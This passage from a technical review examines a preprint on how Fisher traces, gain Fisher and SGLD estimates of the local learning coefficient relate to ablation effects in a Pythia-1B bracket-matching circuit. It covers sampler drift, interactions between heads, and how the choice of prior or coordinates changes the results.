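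The gain Fisher measures the effect of slightly changing a component's output, while ablation reduces the same output to zero. Its correlation of 0.97 with ablation effects therefore shows that small ablations predict full ones, which is useful but provides little evidence about degeneracy among the weights. When the researchers adjusted for the gain Fisher, the correlation between the trace and ablation effects fell from 0.51 to 0.07. Reducing an output moves it towards zero, the replacement value in a zero ablation, which weakens their suggestion that the gain Fisher has the advantage of needing no replacement value.

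### Groups and pairs of components

The eight heads in the first layer can partly compensate for each other. At training step 32,000, removing all eight reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80 logits (the scores the model converts to probabilities). The effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08.

Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of their individual ablation effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in the effect of ablating the heads together. This is expected, because the trace of the joint Fisher matrix leaves out the entries that link one head to another. It therefore equals the sum of the separate traces and can't reveal redundancy between heads.

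To study interactions directly, Ji and colleagues measured how changing one component's output altered the model's response to changing another's, leaving out what the Fisher matrix already describes. The modularity argument depends on higher-order terms of this kind. The team compared this measure with the part of a joint ablation's effect that the separate ablations and a linear model of the logits didn't explain.

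For 43 pairs of circuit components, the median correlation over training was 0.14 to 0.16 on three new sets of inputs, compared with about 0.05 for 43 control pairs. The correlation is weak, but it appeared in all three sets, with confidence intervals above zero. It may not be typical of the whole circuit, because 28 of the 43 pairs consist of two first-layer heads.

### How far the sampler moves

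The LLC is a local quantity, so its estimator should draw parameter settings that still behave like the trained network. Ji and colleagues set limits of 0.02 nats on the divergence from the original predictions and two percentage points on the change in accuracy, with similar limits on the loss and the weights. They then checked whether draws from SGLD stayed within them.

The noise alone is enough to cause trouble. With a step size of 0.00001, each step adds noise with variance 0.00001 to every weight. After 160 steps, a typical weight has moved by √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04, about three times the typical weight in this model. The researchers tested the full model and five components at four checkpoints, with two sampling runs for each:

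| Sampler settings | Movement relative to typical weight | Runs that ended within the limits | Full model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling | 0 | – | 1.38 |
| Standard, step size 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, step size 0.0001 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Weak pull (their own sweep) | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Very strong pull | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The weights moved far, and not only along free directions, where the distance would be harmless. With the smaller standard step, the median divergence was 1.56 nats, 78 times the limit. The full model's loss also fell below its starting value, since the sampler was in effect training the model on the bracket task. This made nearly all the LLC estimates negative. Using the behavioural loss would prevent negative estimates but wouldn't by itself keep the draws close.

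Limiting movement to 5% of a typical weight would require a pull γ towards the trained weights of about 700,000. The standard setting here was 100, and Lau and colleagues recommended 1 to 10. At 700,000, the pull overwhelms the loss, so the draws come from a Gaussian around the trained network. Their average loss still measures the Fisher trace, but it can't be used to count constrained directions.

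Ji and colleagues therefore discard draws outside the limits. They still can't sample the count, because their method is reliable only where the draws stay close to the same kind of Gaussian. More elaborate samplers failed their convergence checks at low temperatures. The team calculated the count from the Fisher eigenvalues instead, so the study has no direct sample of the LLC at the scales where it would differ most from the trace.

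Users of the estimator already acknowledge that it needs careful tuning. *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026), the software library that supplied the standard settings, warns that all sampling is sensitive to the settings used. Its introductory example uses a step size of 0.001, which is much larger than those in the test and would tend to move the weights further unless another setting compensated.

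How far SGLD can acceptably move a weight depends on the network. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports choosing γ between 1 and 5 after tuning SGLD for numerical stability. With these values, a long run lets a weight that has no effect on the loss vary by about 0.45 to 1. That may be acceptable in a small network with large weights, but in Pythia-1B it would be dozens of times the typical weight.

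The criticism also doesn't necessarily apply to every version of SGLD. The test used plain SGLD, while Hitchcock and Hoogland got their most accurate results with adaptive step sizes. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also uses an adaptive version, and notes that the estimate makes sense as an approximation to the true LLC near a local minimum. Pythia-1B wasn't at a minimum of the bracket loss. Repeating the test with an adaptive sampler and the behavioural loss would separate these problems.

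SGLD estimates may give useful rankings even when the draws travel too far for the estimates to be read as counts of constrained directions. Over training, estimates from the weak-pull sweep had a correlation of 0.46 with a probe's accuracy at recovering the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. None of the local measures tracked this accuracy. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, however, the correlation was only 0.02, so the estimates didn't show when the model learned this distance.

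### What the coefficient adds to curvature

If the loss near a trained network is almost quadratic, the LLC estimator adds little to what we could calculate from the Fisher matrix. Ji and colleagues found the loss to be nearly quadratic within the limits of their tests. They moved each component's weights in random directions and compared the average loss with the quadratic prediction. The median difference was 0.65% when weights moved by about 10% of their typical size, and 2.5% when they moved by 20%. At s = 10,000, higher-order terms changed the count by about 0.03%. Under the quadratic approximation, the count is half the effective number of well-determined parameters, a quantity David MacKay proposed in 1992.

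Earlier results fit this pattern. In an appendix to their study of attention heads, Wang and colleagues repeated some measurements with the trace of the Hessian. The trace also detected some of the training stages and separated groups of heads, although they found it harder to interpret in some cases. Curvature may therefore explain much of what the refined coefficients detected.

Higher-order structure could still be present. A single head in Pythia-1B has about 2.1 million parameters, so an average over random directions could easily hide a few unusual ones. *Measuring Dead Directions* reports such a direction in a small network trained until it generalised. The loss along it rises as the sixth power of the distance, which gives a learning coefficient of 1/6, while the curvature is zero. However, the SGLD sampler converged for the whole network and for one block, but not for this direction,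 whose exponent came from a different method. So the learning coefficient can contain information that curvature lacks, even if the usual estimator has difficulty measuring it.

### Coordinates, priors and ordinary text

*Interpreting Complexity* also argues for the LLC on the grounds that Hessian-based methods depend on how the parameters are written. The exact LLC doesn't, but estimates of it at a finite scale do. For example, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.25 to the count at s = 1. If we measure the same weight in units ten times as large, its curvature becomes 100 and its contribution rises to 0.495. Both contributions approach 0.5 as s grows.

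The choice matters in practice. Ji and colleagues repeated their final-checkpoint comparison with a different prior, the Gaussian that determines how widely the draws spread before the loss is taken into account. They also tested the model on brackets in natural text:

| Typical change allowed by the prior | Correlation on bracket strings | Correlation on natural text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the typical weight in each matrix | 0.64 | 0.16 |
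| 0.001 for every weight | 0.86 | 0.56 |

On natural text, the agreement between geometry and ablation nearly disappears with the main prior, but much of it remains with the other prior. The second prior changed both the overall size of the perturbations and their distribution among the weights, so the experiment can't show which change caused the difference. With the main prior, doubling one matrix and halving another doesn't affect the result, which is an advantage but doesn't make it the only reasonable choice. The natural text is also a limited test because it contained only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and nobody had identified the circuit on it.

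The choice of coordinates can change how a component appears to develop during training. In units based on the final model's weights, half the Fisher trace of one late attention head in the circuit was 0.048 at the start of training and 0.050 at the end. In units based on the weights at each checkpoint, it rose from 0.001 to 0.050. The head therefore appears to become far more constrained only in the second set of units. The gain Fisher avoids this ambiguity because it depends on the component's output, not on how its weights are scaled.

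The study is a recent preprint about one model and one synthetic task. When the researchers remeasured 33 of the components on new bracket strings, the Fisher trace had the same correlation with ablation effects as before (0.55). The result is therefore unlikely to be due to the particular strings, but it may not hold for other circuits or models. The components are also whole heads and MLPs, which may not be the natural units of the computation. A component that contains several mechanisms could have a large trace because of one and a large ablation effect because of another.
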